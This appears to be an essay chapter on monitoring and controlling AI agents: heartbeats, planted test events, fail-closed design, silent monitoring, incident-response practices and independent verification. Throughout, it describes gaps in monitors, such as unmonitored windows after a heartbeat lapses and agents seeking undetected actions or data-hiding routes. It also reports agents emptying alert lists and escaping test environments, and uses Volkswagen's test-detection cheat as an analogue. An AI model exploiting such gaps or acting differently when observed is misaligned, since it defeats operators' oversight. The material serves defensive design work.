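The simplest evidence that a monitor is running is a heartbeat, a short signal it sends at fixed intervals. *Automated Calibration System for a High-Precision Measurement of Neutrino Mixing Angle θ13* (2013) describes a similar arrangement in the equipment that calibrated the detectors of the Daya Bay neutrino experiment. The main program read the sensors once or twice a second and, if it found signs of danger, stopped the motors and cut their power. A second program, the watchdog, raised an alarm if the main program failed to update its log about once a second.

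With an AI agent, the operator may want missing signals to stop the agent too. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every 10 seconds, and a separate machine stops the agent after three missed signals. The worst moment for a crash is just after a signal. The next three signals are due 10, 20 and 30 seconds later, so the agent runs unmonitored for 30 seconds. At two actions a second, this allows

30 s × 2 actions/s = 60 actions.

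If the monitor crashes just before a signal is due, the agent can run unmonitored for about 20 seconds, or 40 actions. Any delay in stopping it adds to both figures. Ten subagents working at the same pace could take 600 actions in the worst case.

The operator could stop the agent sooner, but then a signal lost in the network may stop an agent whose monitor is fine. Suppose the network loses 1% of signals, each independently of the others. The monitor sends 8,640 signals a day, which gives roughly these results:

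| Missed signals before a stop | Most actions unseen | False stops a day, one agent | False stops a day, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 86 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.9 | 86 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so three losses in a row will happen more often than the table suggests. A network switch that takes a minute to restart may stop all 100 agents at once.

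The machine that counts the signals can also fail. To allow for this, the operator can have the gateway grant network access for only 30 seconds at a time and renew it whenever a signal arrives. If the monitor or the program that renews access fails, the access expires.

Heartbeats matter most for monitors that only record and report. A monitor that must approve each action does not need them if the gateway treats a missing answer as a refusal, as KAIROS does when a call to its oracle fails.

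A heartbeat shows only that the part of the monitor that sends it is running. When OpenAI's agents emptied the lists of people who received alerts, the monitor kept recording its findings, so its heartbeat would probably have continued too. AUTOSAR, which sets standards for car software, distinguishes three kinds of supervision. Alive supervision checks whether a program reports often enough, deadline supervision checks whether it gets from one point to another in time, and logical supervision checks whether it runs its steps in the right order. An agent's monitor could similarly report in each heartbeat how many actions it has examined. If the gateway has passed 1,200 requests in ten minutes and the monitor has examined none, the monitor has lost its input.

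### Planted events

A monitor may examine every action and still fail to recognise the harmful ones. The operator can test for this by planting events that the monitor should report. For example, a script running under the agent's account could try to send a file of fake customer records to a test server.

Suppose the operator plants 300 such events and the monitor reports all of them. If the monitor misses a share *m* of events like these, the chance that it catches all 300 is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. For *m* = 1%, this is

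0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If the monitor catches all 300 planted events, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, because a monitor that misses 1% or more would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time. If it misses one of the 300, this upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1.6%. In general, the limit for a monitor that catches all *n* planted events is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 events.

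This result applies only to events like the planted ones. If all 300 were file uploads, the operator still doesn't know whether the monitor would notice an agent that hides data in the web addresses it looks up. The calculation also assumes 300 independent tests. If the operator ran 30 scripts ten times each, a monitor that caught a script once would probably catch it every time, so the sample would be closer to 30 and the limit about 10%. The result is even less reliable if an agent is trying to avoid the monitor, because it will look for the kinds of action the monitor misses. People who did not write the monitor's rules should design the events, and the operator should add every real miss to the next test.

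The timing of the tests also matters. If the operator plants all 300 events on one day, the monitor could break the next morning without anyone noticing. Ten evenly spaced events a day for a month would reveal a complete failure within about 2.4 hours. Somewhat irregular times are better, because staff will soon learn to expect a test that always comes at noon.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs much larger tests, in which its staff act as intruders. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes tests requested by two operators of critical infrastructure. At the first, CISA's team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems without the security staff flagging any of it. At the second, the security staff caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA's team then continued as if it had already broken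 in, and the security staff intercepted part of that activity too. Two cases are too few to show how common either result is. But the first operator had a security operations centre, and before the test its managers could easily have taken the lack of alarms as good news.

### A chip that asks questions

Electronic car engine controllers use a design called E-Gas, which combines several of these tests. In a car with an electronic accelerator pedal, software reads the pedal's position and decides how much power the engine should deliver, so a software fault could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of the German car industry association VDA developed E-Gas as a standard way to monitor this software. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2023) calls it a well-trusted architecture that may suit other applications if it fits their time limits and other constraints.

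*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's explanation of the design, describes three levels. Level 1 turns the driver's demand into engine commands. Level 2 is separate software that monitors level 1's inputs and outputs and reacts if they leave the permitted range. Both run on the same processor, so a processor fault could disable both. Level 3 therefore includes a second chip that sends the processor questions and checks the answers. If the processor has to run part of its program to find an answer and that part has failed, the answer will probably be wrong or late, whereas a heartbeat signal might have continued. If the answers are wrong, the chip can cut the power without the processor.

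The guidelines also require a test of the shutoff paths in every driving cycle, meaning each time someone uses the car. Otherwise, a fault there could stay hidden for years, until someone needs the shutoff. Under another guideline, the monitoring should be simple enough to build into a dedicated chip.

For an AI agent, level 1 would be the agent and its harness, level 2 the monitor, and level 3 a small separate machine that controls the network gateway. Every few minutes, this machine could create an action from a template and a random file name, then send it to the monitor for a verdict. The template determines the correct verdict, and the random name keeps anyone from passing off an old verdict as a new one. At the start of each run, the machine would also close the gateway for a few seconds and check that a test connection fails.

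E-Gas was designed to handle faults, and an engine controller does not try to mislead the software that checks it. The two can therefore share a processor in a car, but an agent's monitor also has to be out of the agent's reach. Level 2 checks are easier in a car as well, because engineers can calculate how much power is permissible for a given pedal position, and no such formula exists for an agent's actions. Level 3 applies to agents much better because it only tests whether the monitor works, which does not get harder as the agent becomes more capable.

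### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if the agent stops when its monitor stops working, and fails open if the agent continues without one. The E-Gas designers could choose to cut engine power because they had compared the consequences. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists four safety goals, and only the prevention of unintended acceleration has a safety rating, ASIL B, the second lowest of four levels. Missing acceleration is rated QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. A driver whose engine loses power can usually still steer to the side of the road.

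Even so, the guidelines allow the engine to stop only if no other reaction keeps the car controllable. The controller first treats a fault as assumed, and confirms it only if it persists or recurs. Then it tries smaller remedies, such as restarting one part of the software. An agent could also lose its permissions in stages. If its monitor fails, it might still be allowed to read files but not to change them or use the network.

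The operator and its users lose time and work when a monitor failure stops the agent. If the agent keeps running instead, any harm may fall on other people, such as the owner of a server it breaks into. Operators feel the loss from every stop but rarely feel the harm, so they will probably fail open more often than they should.

Failing closed is the obvious choice for the agent that tidies up a software project overnight, since a stop wastes at most a night's work. It is also right for an agent that has passwords that grant broad access, or a shell and an open internet connection, because it could do a lot of damage in a few minutes. Failing open while someone restarts the monitor is defensible for an agent that can only answer questions from public documents. It may also be defensible where stopping is dangerous, such as when the agent sends out ambulances. But the operator of such a service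 should prepare a better option, and Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

A second monitor reduces how often anyone has to decide what to do with an unmonitored agent. If each of two monitors is down 1% of the time, independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. Over 30 days, the agent would be without a monitor for about 4 minutes instead of 7.2 hours. A faulty update can disable both, though, so the two monitors should receive updates on different days.

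False stops are dangerous because they tempt people to switch the monitor off. In the earlier example, stopping after two missed signals gives 86 false stops a day for 100 agents. If each takes half an hour to investigate, that is 43 hours of work a day, and sooner or later somebody will disable the rule. Stopping after three missed signals cuts the work to less than half an hour a day. It lets through up to 20 more actions after a real failure, but the staff are much more likely to leave it on. Any override of a stop should expire automatically.

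An operator may also shut down far more than necessary. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident reaches may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Saul (2026), who leads an Amazon team that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises them to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

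### From an alarm to a stop

Suppose a monitor detects at 02:10 that an agent is uploading files it should not access. The monitor's rules assign the alarm a severity class. If the class is too low to page anyone, the alarm waits until morning. If the class is high enough, the messaging service looks up the recipients, but the alarm reaches no one if the list is empty or the only engineer on it has left the company.

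In this case the engineer wakes up and reads the message at 02:20, after the agent has taken 1,200 more actions. She wants to disable its account but doesn't know who can approve that. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes the same problem in an exercise with stolen passwords, where the person responsible for the service also wants to know how disabling the account would affect it. If she gets approval at 02:50, the agent will have had 40 minutes, in which it will have taken 4,800 actions.

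Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For a few unmistakable conditions, such as a connection to a forbidden network, the monitor should stop the agent itself and let a person review the stop afterwards. For everything else, the engineer on call should already have authority to stop the agent.

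FedScoop points out that one team may count an alert as a successful test while another also expects investigation and containment. It makes sense to apply the stricter standard to at least some planted events and count them as caught only if the agent stopped. The operator should also record how long each step took, because an average response time of 40 minutes may include 35 minutes spent looking for a manager.

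Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop its work. Lu lists programs that continue to run, tasks the agent has scheduled for later and jobs it has given to other agents. Someone may even have set a program to start when a regular signal from the agent stops, and a shutdown controller would have to disable that program before stopping the agent. To cancel tasks, remove schedules and revoke access, the controller needs a record of everything each agent has started, kept out of the agents' reach. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work too.

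Lu recommends that a separate verifier then look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. This is often easier than judging the agent's work, because the verifier can check whether a process is still running without understanding what it was for. In an emergency, the verifier should make these checks after the stop, since waiting for them would give the agent more time. Neither the controller nor the verifier can recall data that the agent has already sent to another company.

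### Silent monitoring

An agent repeatedly acts, reads the result and plans its next action. If it also reads the monitor's findings, it can correct its mistakes, but it learns what the monitor detects. In November 2026, Lu, of Australia's national research agency CSIRO, proposed withholding the findings from the agent. She calls this silent monitoring and intends it for evaluations, in which developers test what a model can do and how it behaves.

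The monitor receives the agent's tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not query the agent, change the agent's inputs or rewards, or write to storage that the agent can read. Its findings go to a human evaluator and can also trigger a shutdown.

When an agent escapes from an inner test environment but is still inside an outer one, the evaluators may want to know whether it will look for another way out or recruit a second agent. If they warned it, they might only learn how it behaves when it knows someone is watching. Lu would let such a run continue until it could affect real systems or people, exceeds agreed limits, or "can no longer be monitored adequately", so a monitoring failure would end the run.

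The drawback of silent monitoring is that the agent can't use the findings to correct its behaviour. An agent that misunderstands its task in the evening may repeat the mistake all night. KAIROS instead tells the agent what it has withheld, so that the agent can return to the user's task. Lu adds that recording more detail in high-risk runs takes more computing, storage and staff time. A monitor that blocks actions can't be completely silent, because the agent will notice that an action failed. Silent monitoring therefore suits a well-contained evaluation better than everyday use.

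An agent may also guess that someone is monitoring it, and Lu wants the other controls to hold even if it does. She doesn't measure how much silence changes an agent's behaviour, so the case for silence rests on argument so far. An operator who adopts this approach should also hide the heartbeat from the agent. Otherwise an agent that noticed the heartbeat had stopped would know it had up to 30 seconds unobserved.

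### The practices of 16 October 2026

The US standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and CISA gave advice on many of these points in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The document's ten practices, which range from preparation to reporting, deal with agents that, without instruction from anyone, take significant actions that compromise the operator's controls.

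The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for unintended activity and failed controls. An outage could therefore lead an operator to stop an agent that has shown no sign of misbehaving. Such a policy is little use unless it specifies how long an outage may last and who or what stops the agent after that.

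The agencies also recommend that people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses, but they would use AI systems for this only where an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. They also recommend placing canaries, which are baits that no legitimate task would touch, such as a password for an account that nobody uses. If someone tries the password, an agent may have gone outside its permitted area. A canary can reveal an escape that the ordinary monitor missed, but only if the agent uses the bait.

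After an incident, operators should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents, according to the National Law Review. Before restarting, they should rebuild the model, harness and settings from verified copies. They should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. Such a replay tests only detection, as did OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident.

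Recovery from an incident during training should not make future misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer trained the model to avoid whatever set off the alarm, the model might learn to keep misbehaving without setting it off. Lu's proposal to keep findings out of the agent's rewards guards against much the same problem.

The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used its AI systems reasonably. They are mainly for developers that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents.

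TechRadar objects that the monitoring practice leaves out identity systems, which issue accounts and access tokens. This omission matters particularly for shutdowns. Suppose an agent has a token for the company's mail service, and a program on another machine has a copy. The operator stops the agent and its virtual machine, and the monitors of the model, harness, host and network report nothing more. The program can still send mail because the token is still valid. The mail service's log would show this, and the identity system's log might too. TechRadar also notes that the document asks developers to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", so other companies have to cancel the tokens for their own systems.

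The practices partly address identity. They call for revoking the credentials that an agent has accessed and, according to ExecutiveGov, refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But revoking credentials helps only once someone has noticed the incident, so the objection to the monitoring practice still seems fair. NIST's own workshop report supports the objection to some extent. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating a single host may not contain an agent with access to several services, and discussed stronger control over agents' accounts and credentials. An operator can include credentials in the shutdown test by checking that none of the agent's tokens work after the stop.

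## Place the check outside the organisation that runs the AI system

Even if an agent can't alter the monitor, the base layer or the log, the company that runs the agent can. Its staff sign the updates, set the alarm thresholds and decide which alarms count as incidents. If the agent's misbehaviour would embarrass the company, a manager can raise a threshold or leave a bad week out of a report.

Often this doesn't matter. An engineer who reads the overnight log of her own project wants to know what happened, and she would only deceive herself by editing it. It matters when the operator gains from a clean report, perhaps because a regulator would otherwise delay a product. It also matters when other people have to rely on the report, such as a hospital that lets the agent handle patient records. The hospital is equally exposed whether the operator drops alarms or the agent silences the monitor.

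Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that whoever judges an AI system must be separate from the company that runs it. A company's own check may be excellent, he argues, but outsiders can't confirm its results and have to take the company's word for them. He points out that banks don't certify their own capital, drug makers don't approve their own drugs, and a 2002 US law made financial auditors independent of the firms they audit.

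Sawaf goes further and says that internal oversight of AI isn't governance. That seems too strong, and it is partly an argument about a word. A company's own monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database, whether or not we call that governance. His narrower point about confirmation is more convincing, and Volkswagen is a good example of it.

### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Carmakers in the United States must certify that their cars meet limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. In the official test, the car stands in a laboratory with its wheels on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, software in Volkswagen's four-cylinder diesel cars detected when the car was being tested and turned the emission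 controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. When regulators announced the violation in September 2015, Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of these cars in the United States since 2008.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, was among those who exposed this. It had hoped to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected American models to prove it. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, report that their group at West Virginia University proposed a study with a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

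In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars with a portable instrument that measures exhaust while the car is moving. They drove five routes in California, covering a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test in the California regulator's laboratory. The cars are labelled A, B and C in the summary, but the researchers later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The legal limit was about 0.044 grams of NOx per kilometre.

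| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. They had found no fault codes in any of the three cars and had compared the portable instrument with the laboratory's equipment. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than the cold engine at the start of the official test. A diesel could meet the limit on most of the routes, as the BMW did. But the researchers warned that they could not generalise from only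 three cars.

They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so someone who measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), acknowledges that luck helped a good deal. The researchers had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find suitable cars there. The move gave them access to the regulator's laboratory, whose results they needed to show that the same cars passed the official test.

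The study didn't establish why the cars behaved this way, though Thompson and colleagues suspected that some of the Jetta's excess emissions came from the way it cleaned its soot filter. The regulators investigated further, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the final report. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the agreement also placed the parent company under an outside monitor.

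### Choosing when and where to measure

The California laboratory belonged to a regulator independent of Volkswagen, but it still measured low emissions because the cars' software could detect the test. An independent checker therefore also needs to choose when, where and how to measure, without giving notice.

Regulators had some warning of this. Carder and colleagues note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in 1974 and settled for $120,000. A week after the 2015 announcement, EPA (2015) told carmakers to expect additional tests under normal driving conditions. Its letter cited an existing regulation, so the agency already had the right to run such tests. An official told reporters that carmakers would not learn what the tests were, according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. Carder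 and colleagues suggested using driving patterns that are a "surprise" or that change from time to time.

An AI operator can prepare for an announced inspection. If an inspector comes on the first Monday of every quarter, the operator can lower the alarm thresholds and put more people on duty the week before. The results may be unrepresentative even if the operator is honest, because the agent might recognise the standard test and behave differently.

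Suppose the operator sends the inspector a hash of the network gateway's log every hour. The inspector later picks an hour from last month at random, asks for the full log, checks it against the hash, and compares it with the incidents the operator reported. The operator could not have known which hour's log to alter before sending the hash. It could still have routed some actions around the gateway, so the inspector also has to check that no other route exists.

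### Checking a data centre without trusting its owner

Attestation doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the company being checked has physical access to the hardware that signs the reports. The problem is hardest between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agree to run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. Each would want to check the other's data centres but would suspect the other's inspectors of trying to steal its models.

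Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, proposes a design for this case. The parties would add recording equipment to existing AI chips. The design also requires guarded premises, where both sides can see who enters, inspect the cables and watch for hidden radio or sound signals.

In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on processors it made itself. The parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The design therefore doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers nearly impossible between rivals. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In one experiment,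 researchers sabotaged a chip by changing how the factory treated its silicon, without adding components or altering the layout.

Suppose a user sends a question to a model in the monitored data centre:

1. The question enters a group of AI chips through a network cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A device on the cable, called a network tap, computes hashes of all the traffic without interpreting it.
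2. A split fibre carries the same hashes to the operator and the inspector. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed-off set of computers in the same building. At least three separate systems work there, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party.
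5. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the model's computation and compares the answers. It then checks whether the use was permitted.
6. If the systems agree, a short result goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The questions, answers and model never leave the building, even encrypted, and the inspector receives only hashes and short verdicts. A dishonest inspector's machine could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a disagreement, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

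Missing traffic counts as a failed check. A computation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because AI chips round numbers, so the order of additions can slightly change the result. The operator therefore must record details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the computations of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the program was not built for speed.

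### How much a random sample can show

Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed-off computers with zero-knowledge proofs. These let an operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. With one existing method, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers) takes a GPU about 803 seconds, so one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Take a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, and set aside 100 GPUs for proofs. They can check about 10,800 requests. If all of these pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about

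3 / 10,800 ≈ 0.028%

of the day's requests broke the rules.

This is an impressive result for 0.05% of the fleet, but 0.028% of 17 billion is still about 4.7 million requests. Someone who broke the rules in a tenth as many, 470,000 a day, would pass any one day's check with a probability of about 74%. The chance of passing ten days in a row would be only

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

Random checks therefore work well against large or persistent violations, such as secretly serving a forbidden model to millions of people. They can easily miss a single agent run that breaks into another company, because the run may involve only a few hundred requests. To catch such a run, the operator still needs a monitor that examines every action.

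A failed check also doesn't show who is at fault, since the cause might be cheating, a bug or a flipped bit in memory. If the parties excused every failure as a bug, they could cheat safely, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every bug as cheating. Cankaya leaves the procedure for such disputes to the parties.

Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise. Researchers still have to show that optical splitters work on the fastest links and that the equipment for removing hidden signals can run on simple fixed circuits. Judging whether a use was permitted may require AI models, and text in the traffic might mislead them. The network taps also cover only known data centres.

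### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare a wider range of methods for the same purpose. Their working paper, which had not gone through peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A full check has to establish that the declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work, including in hidden data centres. They describe six layers:

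| Layer | What it provides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own work | The most detailed view of what the chips did | Depends on suppliers; may require replacing chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
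| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Fairly simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | Fairly simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
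| National intelligence | Agencies gather information themselves | Possible without the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to verify compliance by itself, so that the layers back each other up. They expect people to find ways around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. States could start using the other three with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

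The layers are probably less independent than they seem. If a company limits a forbidden project to ten loyal employees, whistleblowing and interviews may both fail for the same reason. Network taps and power sensors can also fail together if the guards let someone tamper with both.

Cankaya's design mainly develops the layer of network taps. The two papers disagree somewhat about security features in chips. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to chips that rivals could both trust. Whether the chips can be trusted depends on who is checking whom. A customer checking a cloud company may trust the chip's manufacturer, but a government checking a rival usually won't.

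### Who checks AI developers now

Outside checks on AI developers are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028.

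The value of such checks depends heavily on who appoints the checker. Companies generally choose and pay their own financial auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. Under the accord, a company could let the board committee choose the auditor, rather than leaving the choice to the managers who want to release a model. A regulator could also assign auditors and charge the companies for them.

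The power to dismiss the checker matters just as much. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome finding, though it may face public criticism. If the law requires an audit, the company cannot go without one, but it might still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. To make this harder, the auditor's contract could run for a fixed term and require the company to publish its reasons for ending it early.

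The checker also needs access to the right records. An auditor who receives only a summary of the year's incidents can check little more than the summary. An evaluator embedded in the company could pick runs at random, read the gateway's logs and plant test events without warning the monitoring team. She would need permission to report serious findings to someone outside, or the company could withhold them. People who work beside the same colleagues for years may come to share their views, so the evaluators should rotate periodically.

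### Who checks the monitor

If outsiders check the operator, someone may have to check the outsiders too. Adding another checker never ends this regress, because the new checker may also need checking. People have to stop somewhere, and wherever they stop, they rely on an assumption.

The chain of checks can stop at a component small enough to analyse completely. Cankaya applies this idea to repeating the operator's computations. A small, carefully verified device gives the inputs to a large AI computer but withholds the operator's claimed answer. The large computer can't copy that answer, so the small device can use the large computer without trusting it. Cankaya also cites TrustGuard, a prototype in which a small circuit checks a processor's results before they leave the machine. Its design takes only 3,543 lines. Stopping at such a component assumes that the analysts specified the right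 properties and that the factory built what they analysed.

A chain of trust can also end with a group of checkers that have different interests. In Cankaya's design, the inspector wants to reveal violations and the operator wants to protect its secrets, so each has reason to watch the other's equipment. Each side trusts its own machine, so they don't have to agree on one that both trust. This assumes that the two sides don't collude and that their machines don't share a flaw. The public has to rely on this assumption more than either side does, because two governments that both want their AI companies to grow may not look very hard for violations.

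A chain of checks can also end with public evidence, which anyone may examine. Volkswagen could alter its software but had no control over who measured its exhaust on a public road. Such evidence helps only if somebody collects it, and the cars had been on sale for about five years before the West Virginia team tested them. For AI systems, the owners of the servers that agents contact could publish some of their records, and developers could publish hashes of their logs. Much of the content will have to stay private, so the public could often confirm that a record hasn't changed but couldn't read it.

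### Secrecy, cost and knowledge

AI developers have good reason to keep outsiders away from their models, since a stolen copy could be worth billions. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) considers a similar problem with military drones, whose owners would never let inspectors read all of their software. He proposes dividing a drone's software into closed zones, which inspectors assume may contain AI, and open zones, which they may examine. If the part that fires the weapons is open, inspectors can trace where its commands come from and check that a person gives them. For an AI agent, the gateway and the service that launches new workloads could be open while the model stays closed. Inspectors could then establish what the agent was able to do, but not why it acted as it did.

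Checkers can also create risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification may expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. For example, an audit firm that stored the logs of five developers would be an attractive target for thieves. Baker and colleagues also suggest that if verification equipment can shut down AI chips, several parties should have to approve its use.

The cost of outside checks varies widely. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. The study that exposed Volkswagen cost only about $69,000, because the researchers could measure the exhaust without the company's help. Outsiders should therefore look first for effects they can measure without the operator's help, such as requests arriving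 at other companies' servers.

The objection that outsiders understand less is harder to answer. Mittelsteadt observes that inspectors who can't understand a technology can't verify that it follows the rules, and that even talented engineers may be unable to decipher software produced by machine learning. Sawaf accepts that only the developer's staff can currently see a model at work. He proposes an outside layer that would examine everything passing between the model and its users, but he leaves the technical design to a later paper. Such a layer would have to evaluate actions within seconds, with less knowledge of the system than the developer has.

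Thompson and colleagues could test Volkswagen's cars without understanding their software, because the law limited how much NOx a car could emit over a given distance, and they could measure that on the road. No such limit exists for most of what an agent does. An outsider who finds that an agent deleted 10,000 files can't tell from the log whether the deletion was a serious mistake or part of the task. The developer's staff will usually have to explain such cases, but the outsider should choose which ones and check the explanations against records the staff didn't write.
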